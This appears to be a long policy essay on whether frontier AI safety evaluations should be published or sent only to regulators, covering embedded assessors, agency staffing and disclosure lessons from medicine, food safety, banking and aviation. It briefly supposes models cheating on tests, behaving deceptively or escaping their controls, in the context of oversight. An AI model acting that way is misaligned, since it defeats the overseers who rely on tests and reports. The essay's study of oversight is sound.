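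Staff may hesitate to talk. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that the industry has no standards yet for such work. Thezvi adds that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. All three now call the programme a retreat from the September promise. Transluce also acknowledges that its access is not "employee-like".

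Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the objection is fair. Different terms make the assessments hard to compare, because a finding of "no serious problems" is weaker evidence when the assessor had less access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its conditions and limits publicly as essential, and Transluce will list the access it asked for and whether OpenAI granted it. These disclosures at least let readers judge roughly how much to discount each finding.

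### Who picks and pays the assessor

METR takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, and Transluce is accepting no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Anthropic concedes that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Paying its own evaluator is in tension with Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which lists independence among the things an evaluator needs. Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but the team doing the evaluation may care a lot about keeping the contract.

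Refusing payment solves only part of the problem, because the company still controls access. Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish, while those in the upper two can publish without it, subject to redactions. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards, and will have read its criticism before deciding. SecureBio's own rules on unfavourable findings should help it resist pressure to soften that criticism, but a newer organisation with nothing else to offer would feel the pressure more.

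Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect, since a bank does not choose its examiners.

### Outside checks on classified assessments

None of these assessors can check the American government's classified cyber tests. In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed giving that job to federally funded research and development centres, independent organisations that do long-term research under government contracts. Its candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. The Defense Department would designate qualified centres to act as assessors between the developers and the agencies that classify models under Executive Order 14409, but those agencies would still make the final decision.

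The centres already have secure facilities, cyber experts and Defense Department contracts, so the Federation expects the extra cost to be manageable. Their agreements with government sponsors restrict outside work, so unlike evaluators paid by developers, they don't depend on money from the companies they would be judging.

The centres depend on the government, though. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the centres and also pays for much of their work. The Federation sees their existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage, and those relationships would help them start quickly. A centre could probably tell the NSA without much awkwardness that its scoring program was faulty, but it would find it harder to accuse its sponsor of favouring one company over another. METR, by contrast, can criticise the government freely but needs the companies to give it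 access.

The proposal would make secret testing more accurate, which is useful even if nothing becomes public. To reassure outsiders too, the centre could announce after each review whether it agreed with the agency's decision, without revealing a score, a task or even the threshold. If the agency kept overruling the centre, Congress would see the pattern and could ask why.

### Catching errors and telling people about them

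The earlier Heron example gives a rough idea of what selected access can add. Suppose six embedded assessors each have a 20 percent chance of noticing the faulty scoring program, the same as an official. Together they have a 74 percent chance of catching it, compared with 67 percent for the five government reviewers and 87 percent for forty outsiders with the full evidence. If the assessors cannot talk to the engineers who wrote the program, and each one's chance falls to 10 percent, the team's chance falls to 47 percent. Restricting conversations could therefore reduce the chance of detection more than losing two or three members of the team would.

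A small embedded team is therefore about as useful for finding errors as a few more officials, and it has the same problem of shared blind spots. METR now assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could easily affect both assessments. Publishing more of the evidence would guard against this better than adding a seventh METR employee.

Embedded assessors are more useful than officials mainly because they can tell the public what they conclude. If a company's public summary is rosier than its private report, they can correct it without revealing the secrets. Their reports have to be redacted, like any public report, and readers have to trust them as they would an official. Whether that trust is reasonable depends partly on whether the public would notice if an assessor disappeared after finding something bad.

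The later arrangements handle this better than the February pilot did because the parties announced them in advance. Apollo has promised two reports and Transluce one, so if any of the three does not appear in 2027, journalists will know which organization to ask about it.

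## Whether governments and companies have the staff

Few organisations could spare a team like Apollo Research's at OpenAI. Both sides of the dispute over publication cite this shortage of expertise, but they draw four different conclusions from it:

1. Government technical teams are too small to interpret every result, so results should be public.
2. Those teams should spend their time testing models instead of preparing publications, or governments should enlarge them.
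3. Company safety teams are small too, and writing public reports takes time from safety work.
4. Outside experts are also scarce, so publishing a result does not guarantee that anyone competent will read it.

How much weight each argument deserves depends largely on how big the shortage is.

### How many people governments have

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, as it had in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A federal loan of another $10 million, spread over 2025 and 2026, brought the 2026 total to about $15 million. UK AISI has £66 million (about $88 million) a year. ABC News puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* includes the loan and puts UK AISI's budget at almost six times CAISI's. Fiscal year 2026 ended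 in September, so the gap has since widened unless other funding has replaced the loan.

CAISI's headcount is harder to pin down. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 93 positions for the whole AI programme of CAISI's parent institute, of which CAISI is only a part. IFP has published a cost model that gives a rough figure. It assumes that each employee costs about $350,000 a year including benefits and support, adds 10 percent for other overheads, and then adds 18 percent for contractors and computing:

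budget = staff × $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18

IFP recommends that CAISI have 184 staff and a budget of about $84 million. At that cost per person, $10 million pays for about 22 people and $15 million for about 33. But IFP assumes senior salaries for everyone. The 34 new CAISI posts in NIST's budget request have an average salary about a quarter lower, and at that rate the same money would pay for 29 to 44 people. Thirty is a reasonable working estimate, not counting anyone on loan from another agency.

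CAISI does not seem to be growing. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* describes six small teams, and at the end of September all of them were "not hiring at this time". UK AISI was still recruiting in August, when it posted a vacancy for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*.

The AI Office in Brussels has more than 140 staff. Just over 40 of them, most with technical backgrounds, work in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety and compliance units together have 71 people and expect about 40 more posts in 2027. Even then, they would have far fewer than the 200 people that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, thought they needed, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI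 Office*.

| Body | Annual budget | All staff | Technical staff working on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10m, plus $5m from the loan in 2026 | About 30 (estimate) | Most of them |
| UK AISI | £66m (about $88m) | About 250 in August 2025 | More than 100 |
| EU AI Office | €46.5m in initial funding | More than 140 | Most of the 40 or so in the safety unit |
| CAISI as IFP proposes | $84m | 184 | About 160 |

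For the state offices, expertise may be a bigger problem than staff time. California's Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with wildfires, earthquakes and floods, and New York's new office sits inside a department that supervises banks and insurers. If eight large developers each sent a state four summaries a year on the risks of internal use, and each summary took two days to read, one employee could read them all in 64 working days and have most of the year left for incident reports. But this employee would have to recognise when a bland sentence about monitoring describes a serious weakness, and a state may find it hard to hire even one person who can. New York can get help by passing the summaries to CAISI, but this would add to CAISI's workload.

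The American staff shortage is probably least severe for cyber tests. The NSA, which has a leading role in the classified ones, is far larger than CAISI and employs many cyber specialists. But the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, which shares responsibility for those tests, had nearly 1,000 fewer staff in April 2026 than in January 2025, according to MeriTalk. The small size of CAISI's teams matters more for tests of biological knowledge and deceptive behaviour.

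### What a year's reports would take to check

Interpreting test results properly is slow. IFP describes evaluators searching through hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to find out whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty, which the summary score doesn't show.

A rough estimate of the yearly workload requires three assumptions: eight developers each publish five substantial reports a year (40 in total), a full-time reviewer works 200 days a year, and examining one safety argument in depth takes 80 staff-days, about the same as the outside review of DeepMind's scheming safety case.

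| What reviewers do with each report | Staff-days per report | Staff-days a year | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read it closely and note what is missing | 5 | 200 | 1 |
| Also check the test methods and question the company | 20 | 800 | 4 |
| Examine one safety argument in depth | 80 | 3,200 | 16 |
| Examine four in depth, for example on cyber, biology, deception and AI R&D automation | 320 | 12,800 | 64 |

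CAISI's staff can't spend all their time reading developers' reports, because they also run their own tests, examine Chinese models and write guidelines, and the administration's AI Action Plan gave CAISI seventeen tasks. If all 30 staff members spent a fifth of their time on developers' reports, they would do the work of six full-time reviewers. Six reviewers could check the methods in all 40 reports, but examining one argument in each would take 16 reviewers.

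UK AISI's 100 technical staff would amount to 20 reviewers on the same basis, enough to examine one argument per report. Examining four would occupy almost two-thirds of the staff full time. The AI Office could match those 20 reviewers if its safety unit spent half its time on reports, which is plausible because supervising developers is its job. However, the office has more companies to deal with, and Forkast reports that it has sent formal information requests to more than 30.

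These totals don't show the shortage within each specialty, because a cyber expert is little help with a biology test. If each of the 40 reports has a biology chapter that takes 20 days to check, checking them all would take four full-time biologists. If CAISI's six teams were equal in size, its chemistry and biology team would have about five people, and that team also has to build its own tests.

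The number of reports is a guess, and doubling it would double every total. The estimate is still good enough to conclude that CAISI probably has enough people to notice that Heron's report omits the token budget, but does not have enough to find the fault in Heron's scoring program and in every comparable program that year.

### Publishing because government teams are small

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, made a version of this argument in June after the halt to CAISI's reports. Budd (2026) asked two White House officials in a letter to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", because its work helps companies and independent researchers follow frontier AI. He also praised the NSA's security expertise, so he was not asking officials to choose between secret testing and public research.

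The workload estimate partly supports the argument. To examine one safety argument in each report, CAISI would need ten more full-time reviewers than it can spare, or 2,000 more staff-days a year. Outsiders could do some of that work at no cost to the government.

But publication would give officials more to do. If each of the 40 reports drew ten outside complaints and each complaint took half a day to check, checking them would occupy one full-time employee. That seems worthwhile if outsiders do anything like 2,000 days of useful work, but not if they mostly send complaints.

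The argument also gets weaker as government teams grow. The CAISI that IFP proposes would have about 160 technical staff, and a fifth of their time would equal 32 reviewers, twice the number needed to examine one argument per report. Anyone who supports publication only because CAISI is small should be willing to drop that support once CAISI is large. IFP wants a much bigger CAISI but still generally prefers public disclosure, so it must think publication has other benefits, such as bringing in outsiders who think differently.

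### Testing instead of publishing, or hiring more testers

In spring 2026 the administration evidently expected CAISI both to test models and to write for the public, although one could conclude instead that 30 people have no time for the writing. In its budget request, NIST sought an extra $16 million, with $11 million for rapid testing and $5 million for research and published evaluations. With the extra money, it aimed to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027, rising to 12 by 2029, compared with four in 2027 without it.

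The $5 million also pays for research, so it is a poor estimate of the cost of publication alone. Suppose that writing, redacting and clearing a public report takes 20 staff-days once the testing is finished. Eight reports would then take 160 staff-days, less than 3 percent of a year's work for a staff of 30. Even if each report took three times as many staff-days, a government would give up fairly little testing to publish the results.

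UK AISI also shows that publication can be quick. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model. The institute keeps much of its research private, so it has not had to prepare everything for outside readers.

The best reply is that deciding what to publish takes time from the experts needed for testing. Only someone who understands the firewall trick can decide how much of Heron's report is safe to publish, and that person may be needed the same week to test a rival's model. This is a good reason to delay publishing some results and to hire more people, but a weak reason never to publish.

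Hiring more testers has wide support. The table uses IFP's cost model to convert the main proposals into staff.

| Proposal for CAISI | Annual budget | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bill approved by the House science committee | $20m | 44 |
| IFP's limited version | $26m | 57 |
| Administration's request for 2027 | $27m | 59 |
| America First Policy Institute | $50–100m | 110–220 |
| IFP's fully equipped version | $84m | 184 |
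| Rep. Jay Obernolte's estimate of the eventual need | Close to $100m | Up to 220 |

IFP treats both its own $84 million and the America First Policy Institute's range as minimums, because managing the automation of AI research would require much more. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the administration's request at $28 million, though that figure is slightly uncertain. Obernolte sponsored the $20 million bill but considers that sum too low. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the $20 million would let CAISI do much what it does now, "a little bit better, and a little bit more".

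More funding would not bring in staff immediately. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in July that CAISI could use more resources, but that people who can test models earn far more in the private sector. Under its request, NIST would pay most of its new specialists about $144,000 or $169,000. UK AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 (about $195,000). The AI Office recently advertised jobs paying $55,000 to $120,000, though low taxes partly make up for the lower salaries. Top technical staff at AI companies can earn more than $1 million a year.

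Nationality rules also affect hiring. CAISI hires only American citizens and the AI Office only Europeans, while UK AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. UK AISI launched in late 2023 and had about 90 technical staff in August 2025. At that rate, CAISI would need more than two and a half years to reach the roughly 160 technical staff in IFP's plan, and it would be choosing from a smaller pool. A Senate bill introduced in February would, according to MeriTalk, widen federal authority to hire technical AI experts, which might help as much as the money.

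OpenAI's *Building A Stronger AI Safety Authority* asks the government to give CAISI permanent funding, flexible hiring rules and better infrastructure before giving it significant new duties. That order is sensible for an agency of 30 people, but it would also suit a developer that wants to put off stricter oversight, because CAISI might not be ready for years.

Some of the extra money would have to go on computing. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports UK AISI's warning that low-budget tests can understate a model's cyber abilities and that the most informative tests may be expensive. So far, computing can still be cheap compared with staff, though longer tests with bigger budgets could change that. Twelve Zero Energy runs at the median cost of $168 come to about $2,000, little more than one day of a technical employee's time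 at IFP's rate.

A CAISI with 184 people could publish all of its results or none of them. More staff would not guarantee that its results influence decisions. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's models days before the government restricted them in June, and Transformer found that CAISI's results had little influence on the decision. System cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found and none from CAISI. The difference in staff may explain this, though CAISI may also have found problems that the companies did not credit to it.

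### The time reporting takes from company safety teams

Companies can make the same complaint about their own staff. The people who understand a dangerous-capability test well enough to describe it are usually the ones who ran it, and writing about it takes them away from testing the next model or improving its safeguards.

Suppose Heron's developer has 30 people on its safety team and each model report takes 60 staff-days. Five reports a year would take 300 staff-days, or 5 percent of the team's time. For a smaller developer with eight safety staff, the same five reports would take 19 percent, which is a serious loss. But California's most demanding rules apply only to large developers, which can afford to hire more safety staff.

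Publication accounts for only part of the 60 days. A company needs a written record of its tests to decide whether to release the model, even if no one else reads it. Suppose that record takes 40 days, the extra detail a regulator wants takes 12, and a redacted public version takes 8. Sending the report only to government would then save 8 days per model, or 40 days a year, which is less than 1 percent of a 30-person team's time. These figures are invented, but the proportions are plausible because a confidential report usually has to contain more than a public one, as it does under the EU Code.

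The shortage of safety staff at companies is therefore mostly a reason to limit reporting of any kind. It is a weak reason to send results only to government, and it could favour publication where one public document replaces separate answers to several agencies.

Publishing safety results creates work after the report is written. Journalists ask questions, rivals quote the worst numbers, and lawyers may want to approve every sentence. But a company can ignore a blogger's questions more easily than a regulator's, so confidential reporting can take more work.

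A reporting rule can also waste staff time. A company can quickly report the number of attempts in each test, since it has that in its records, but an essay on its "approach to safety culture" could take a week to write, and readers might learn almost nothing from it.

### Whether outside experts would read the reports

Governments, companies and independent evaluators all recruit from much the same small group of experts, and publishing Heron's report doesn't enlarge that group. UK AISI's staff include people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The AI Office hired a specialist from UK AISI, and at least two AI Office staff moved to UK AISI in 2025. If CAISI hired 150 people, some would come from the outside organisations that now check companies' reports.

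The EU's scientific panel has 60 independent members. If each spent ten days a year reading developers' reports, they would supply 600 staff-days, equal to three full-time reviewers. They could check the methods in 30 of the 40 reports, or examine one safety argument in each of seven or eight.

That is useful, but somebody would have to assign the work, or all 60 might read about the same few prominent models. A government can assign an official to read even a dull report. The AI Office can also appoint members of its panel to evaluate a model, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, so a government can use outside experts without publishing anything.

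Even so, the scarcity of experts is a weaker objection than it first appears, because readers can benefit from a test's result without being able to check the test. Budd's letter cites CAISI's published research on security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, which helps American businesses decide whether to use them. A hospital's security manager could use Heron's 65 percent score in the same way, as long as the hospital trusts whoever measured it. A shortage of AI evaluators makes it more important that a trusted body publishes its conclusions, since such readers cannot produce their own.

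The objection is stronger when it comes to catching errors, and a company shouldn't treat silence after publication as approval. Governments could pay outsiders to do some of the reading. UK AISI already has more than £15 million for research grants, although these mainly fund work on solutions to AI risks.

### Ways to save reviewers' time

A shared report format would help companies more than reviewers. A developer could write one full report and mark which parts go to the public, to California or to the AI Office, instead of writing several similar documents. Reviewers would spend less time looking for token budgets and numbers of attempts. If this cut a methods check from 20 days to 15, it would save 200 days over 40 reports, equivalent to one full-time reviewer. It would do little for the in-depth work, because a shared format doesn't make a faulty scoring program easier to find.

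Shared software could save more staff time. UK AISI gives away many of its evaluation tools, including Inspect. When two testers use the same software, one can rerun the other's test without rebuilding it, if the tasks and the model are available.

Delaying publication spreads the same work over a longer period. If five developers release models in the same month, checking their methods takes 100 staff-days, which would occupy five of CAISI's six notional reviewers all month. Allowing two months would occupy between two and three. But customers may have moved on to a newer model by the time the results are published, as with delays to the embedded assessors' reports. CAISI could publish the score and test conditions when the model comes out, which takes little staff time, and add the full analysis later.

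Automated review could change staffing needs the most. An automated auditor has examined more than 34,000 benchmark tasks, far more than any of these government teams could read. An AI system could check each report against a list of required details, search long transcripts for signs of cheating, and look for claims in a public summary that are more favorable than the confidential version.

Suppose such a system flags 50 possible problems in each of the 40 reports. If a person takes half an hour to check each one, checking all 2,000 takes 1,000 hours, or about 125 working days. That is work for well under one full-time reviewer, compared with four for checking the methods by hand. But if each check takes half a day, because the reviewer has to rerun part of a test, the work takes 1,000 days and the system saves no staff time.

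Cheap automated review would help both officials and outsiders, so it doesn't settle who should see the results. But it weakens the objection that nobody would read a published report, because a graduate student could run a first check on all 40. The student's system could work only with what the company had published. If Heron's report left out the scoring program, only someone with confidential access could have an AI reviewer check the program for the fault, and that person would be wise not to rely solely on a model made by Heron's developer.

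## What disclosure has done in other industries

Nobody has compared AI developers that publish their safety results with similar developers that report only to government. There are too few frontier developers to divide into groups, but researchers have had more to compare in medicine, food safety, banking and aviation.

### Hospital scores in Wisconsin

In autumn 2001 the Alliance, a group of Wisconsin employers that buys health care together, published a report rating 24 local hospitals on deaths and complications. The Madison newspaper carried it as an insert, and employers sent it to workers' homes. In *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003) randomly assigned the state's other 98 general hospitals to receive either a private report on their own results or no report. After dropping seven hospitals, mostly for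 lack of usable data, they had 115 to compare across the three groups.

Scores varied most for childbirth, and hospitals thought haemorrhage after delivery explained many of the low ones. The table shows what the low-scoring hospitals said they were doing nine months later, and their scores after two years, which Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2005) reported in *Hospital Performance Reports*.

| Hospitals with poor childbirth scores | Public report | Private report | No report |
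|---|---|---|---|
| Working to reduce haemorrhage after nine months | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Still scoring poorly after two years | 1 of 8 | Two-thirds of 15 | Almost two-thirds of 12 |

The groups are small, so 88 percent means seven hospitals out of eight. The advantage of public over private reports also depends on whether one large hospital is included. When the researchers adjusted for hospital size, the public and private groups improved by about the same amount, and both improved more than the group with no report. The gap between public and private returned when they excluded the large hospital, which had got worse after its public report. Excluding a case that doesn't fit can bias the result, though it would also be odd to let one hospital cancel out the rest. In every version of the analysis, hospitals with public reports improved more than those with no report.

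The 24 hospitals in the public report were not chosen at random, and local employers may already have been pressing them to improve. The nine-month figures also rely on hospitals' own reports, but the two-year scores come from state records.

Patients did not move to better hospitals in the following year, and low-scoring hospitals had not expected them to. These hospitals had expected the report to hurt their public image, which seems to have been enough to make them act. They also resented the report, and staff at hospitals in the public report rated its validity at 2.1 out of 5, compared with 2.6 among staff who received private reports.

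An AI company might respond to embarrassment in the same way, but only if the published score makes it look bad. A high complication rate never attracts patients to a hospital, but a high score on a test of breaking into computer systems may attract customers who want a capable model. Scores for safeguards are closer to complication rates.

The hospital scores came from state records that outsiders could already obtain. Hospitals acted after someone turned those records into a ranking that newspaper readers could understand. Hibbard and colleagues think a report must circulate widely, show at a glance which hospitals did best and worst, and lead hospitals to expect another. Few system cards come close to meeting these conditions. A shared set of tests might change companies' behaviour more than longer reports from each company.

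The Wisconsin case is a weaker guide to what happens when results go only to government. The private reports went to the hospitals themselves, and no official was waiting for a response. An AI developer also already knows its own scores. A confidential report to someone who could restrict Heron would probably have more effect on its developer than the private reports had on those hospitals.

### Surgeons who avoided sicker patients

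New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and each surgeon's in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Several studies credited New York's reports with dramatic improvements in care, but surgeons can lower their published death rates by turning away the patients most likely to die.

Suppose a surgeon sees 80 fairly healthy patients and 20 very sick ones. Surgery kills 2 percent of the healthier group and 10 percent of the sick group, but 20 percent of the sick group die without it. If the surgeon operates on everyone, the published death rate is 3.6 percent. If the surgeon refuses the sick patients, the published rate falls to 2 percent, but expected deaths among all 100 patients rise from 3.6 to 5.6. Both states adjusted their figures for patients' health, but surgeons usually know things about a patient that the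 records leave out.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) looked for this effect among elderly heart attack patients, whom hospitals cannot easily turn away, and among patients who had bypass surgery. It compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in the rest of the country from 1987 to 1994. Judging by their earlier hospital use, bypass patients in the two states became about 4 to 5 percent healthier relative to those elsewhere. Heart attack patients as a whole did not, so surgeons had evidently become choosier about whom they operated on.

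Bypass operations increased, but only among healthier patients. Sicker heart attack patients did worse. The share who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 percent. But more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which are probably better at treating them. Dranove and colleagues still concluded that the reports did more harm than good, at least at first.

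The study covers two states, elderly patients and only the first few years, so it could have missed slower improvements in surgeons' skill. The rise in deaths among sicker patients was statistically significant in only one of its two main versions. But in a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 percent of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier patients because of the reports.

AI developers can choose which models they report on and, where the rules allow, which tests they run, much as surgeons can choose their patients. Dranove and colleagues detected this selection among surgeons by counting everyone who might have needed surgery. The equivalent for AI would be a report on every model above a certain size, including those the company uses only internally, because reporting only on released models lets the company choose which ones are counted.

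### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In January 1998 Los Angeles County introduced cards that show diners a restaurant's hygiene grade. The economists Jin and Leslie found that inspection scores rose, customers paid attention to the grades, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent compared with the rest of California. The cards became one of the best-known successes of public disclosure. Nearly 30 other places, including New York City, have since adopted restaurant grades, and supporters often cited the 20 percent figure.

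Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, showed that the figure is unreliable. The original study used hospital records from 1995 to 1999, but they used records from 1983 to 2009 and found that a large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades were introduced. Admissions in Los Angeles had peaked in 1994 and were already falling. They also found the same apparent effect when they applied the original method to other Southern Californian counties that had not changed their grading rules.

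In a published reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their comparison with the rest of the state but acknowledged that the fall in illness was not significant when compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have affected neighbouring counties too. That would explain the data only if grades in one county reduced illness almost immediately in places whose own rules had not changed. *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019) challenges this idea, which does seem far-fetched.

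Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the other two findings, so the cards may well have improved inspection scores, but there is no longer good evidence that they kept people out of hospital. Published AI safety scores could also improve without making anyone safer, and that would be harder to detect. When Ho's team designed a trial of restaurant grades for Seattle and the surrounding county, they found that hospital admissions fluctuated too much to reveal even a 20 percent effect. AI catastrophes are far rarer than food poisoning, so counting them is unlikely to show whether publication works.

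### What bank regulators reveal

Bank regulators publish some of their assessments and keep others secret. The Federal Reserve publishes the results of its stress tests, which estimate how well large American banks would cope with a severe recession. Examiners' ratings of individual banks stay confidential, partly because a bank can fail if people believe it will.

*Stress tests and information disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) presents a mathematical model in which banks can protect one another by sharing risks. Too much disclosure destroys this arrangement because nobody wants to share risks with a bank known to be weak, but some disclosure may still be necessary to get investors to take part.

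A simplified example shows how both can be true. Strong banks are worth 120 and weak ones 80, and investors can't tell them apart without the regulator's help. They will support any group of banks whose average worth is at least 100.

| What the regulator reveals | Banks supported in good times (6 strong, 4 weak) | Banks supported in bad times (4 strong, 6 weak) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0 |
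| Which banks are strong and which are weak | 6 | 4 |
| The names of two weak banks only | 8 | 8 |

In good times, the ten banks are worth 104 on average, and all of them keep going if the regulator discloses nothing. In bad times the average is 96 and investors would abandon all ten, so the regulator does best by naming two weak banks and leaving the other four weak banks unidentified among the strong ones. An earlier version of Goldstein and Leitner's paper likewise favoured no disclosure in normal times and partial disclosure in bad ones. The published version instead sets out conditions under which full, partial or no disclosure is best.

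This argument for secrecy applies poorly to AI. Developers do not insure one another's models, and publishing Heron's score on a break-in test does not change it. News of weak safeguards might attract attackers, which is the closest parallel to a bank run, but customers would also learn of the risk.

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, by Leitner and Williams, asks whether regulators should reveal the formulas behind a bank stress test. Banks can game a test they understand, but if the test is secret, they may avoid investments that would benefit society for fear of failing. The regulator can reduce that fear by making the test easier, though in some cases it does better to reveal part of the formula.

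The secret threshold in the American cyber test creates a similar tradeoff. A developer that doesn't know the threshold may hold back a feature that would help hospitals find weaknesses in their own networks. Neither paper on stress tests measures how large these effects are in practice, so the papers are more useful for identifying the drawbacks of secrecy and disclosure than for choosing between the two.

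### Device reports that the public could not see

For about two decades, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let some medical device makers report many problems outside its public database. Under its Alternative Summary Reporting programme, they could send the agency quarterly summaries of certain injuries and malfunctions instead of filing each one publicly. The FDA granted 108 of these exemptions, according to MedTech Dive. The agency said the programme made it more efficient to review well-known risks, according to KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm*.

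A surgical stapler that misfires during an operation can cause serious bleeding. The public database held only 84 reports of harm from staplers, while the FDA had received nearly 10,000 through the programme, according to KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA’s Hidden Device Database*. A surgeon who searched the public records would have seen fewer than 1% of the reports.

In March 2019 KFF Health News revealed that an FDA programme had collected 1.1 million medical device reports since 2016 and kept them from the public. The FDA closed the programme and in June released more than 6 million reports, according to ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports*. Nearly half a million of them concerned breast implants. Shortly before the release, an advisory panel recommended stricter rules for surgical staplers.

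The FDA said in its defence that most of the data since 2017 was already public. RAPS's *FDA to End Alternative Summary Reporting* contrasts this with the agency's own figures, which show that it accepted more than 190,000 injury reports through the programme in the first nine months of 2018. The claim and the figures could both be true if one public entry summarised many injuries, but a surgeon who counted entries would still have undercounted the injuries.

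These numbers don't show how many patients the secrecy harmed. Nobody compared staplers whose failures were public with those whose failures were hidden, and a count of reports means little unless we know how many staplers surgeons used. The advisory panel might have recommended stricter rules even without the disclosure. The case does show that a risk can be well known to a regulator and almost unknown to the people who use the product.

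The FDA kept these reports out of public view mainly for convenience. Nobody can use a list of surgical stapler failures to cause harm, so the agency didn't have to weigh the benefit to surgeons against the danger of misuse. The case therefore supports publishing Heron's 65 percent score but gives little support for publishing its firewall trick. AI results also need to be disclosed faster, because a model may be obsolete within months, and journalists exposed the FDA programme only about twenty years after it began.

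### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation provides the best evidence for secrecy. In 1997 a freedom of information law forced Denmark's aviation authority to reveal the contents of the safety reports it had received. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level (Christensen, *Learning from Incidents*, 2007). The Danish parliament responded in 2001 by making reports compulsory and confidential and barring prosecutions based on them. Over the next two years flight safety reports rose by more than 75 percent (Denmark, *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation*, 2003).

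Since Denmark made all three changes at once, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from confidentiality. The earlier fall is better evidence that publicity deters people from reporting, although it comes from a single country. Fear of punishment can also deter them, even without publicity. Julian Moxon, an aviation journalist, reports that Dutch air traffic controllers filed half as many incident reports after a criminal case against three of them. The case concerned a 1998 incident in which an airliner had to abandon its take-off because another aircraft was crossing the runway.

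The American system protects people from the regulator as well as from the press. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up confidential reporting in 1976, it asked NASA to run it because it realised that pilots would not trust an agency that could punish them. NASA is not allowed to tell the FAA who was involved in an incident, and people who report within ten days get limited immunity. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* records a rise from about 3,000 reports a year to 32,000.

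These systems mainly hide who made a report but share much of what it contains. Denmark publishes an anonymised summary every year, with an analysis of the problems and what officials did about them. Sending Heron's results only to CAISI would do almost the reverse, because officials would know which company was involved and the public would learn nothing.

Anonymity is also harder to arrange in AI. Denmark had more than 6,000 licence holders in 2003, so one of them could report anonymously with little risk of being identified. If CAISI announced that an unnamed company's model had escaped its controls, only a handful of companies would fit the description. But anonymity could still protect one engineer among thousands. Aviation's experience is a good reason to protect an employee who reports that managers ignored Heron's faulty scoring program, but a weaker reason to hide the score itself.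 A planned test doesn't depend on anyone admitting a mistake, although a company can avoid bad news by not running the test.

### The 2025 collision near Washington

Collecting reports doesn't help much if nobody acts on them. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, told Congress about the warnings that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had missed (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*).

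Between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and planes near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 13 times a day. An automated system flagged 874 events in the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and FAA reviewers classed none of them as a near collision. After a near miss in 2013, controllers at the airport had proposed moving the helicopter route, but their superiors did not adopt the idea.

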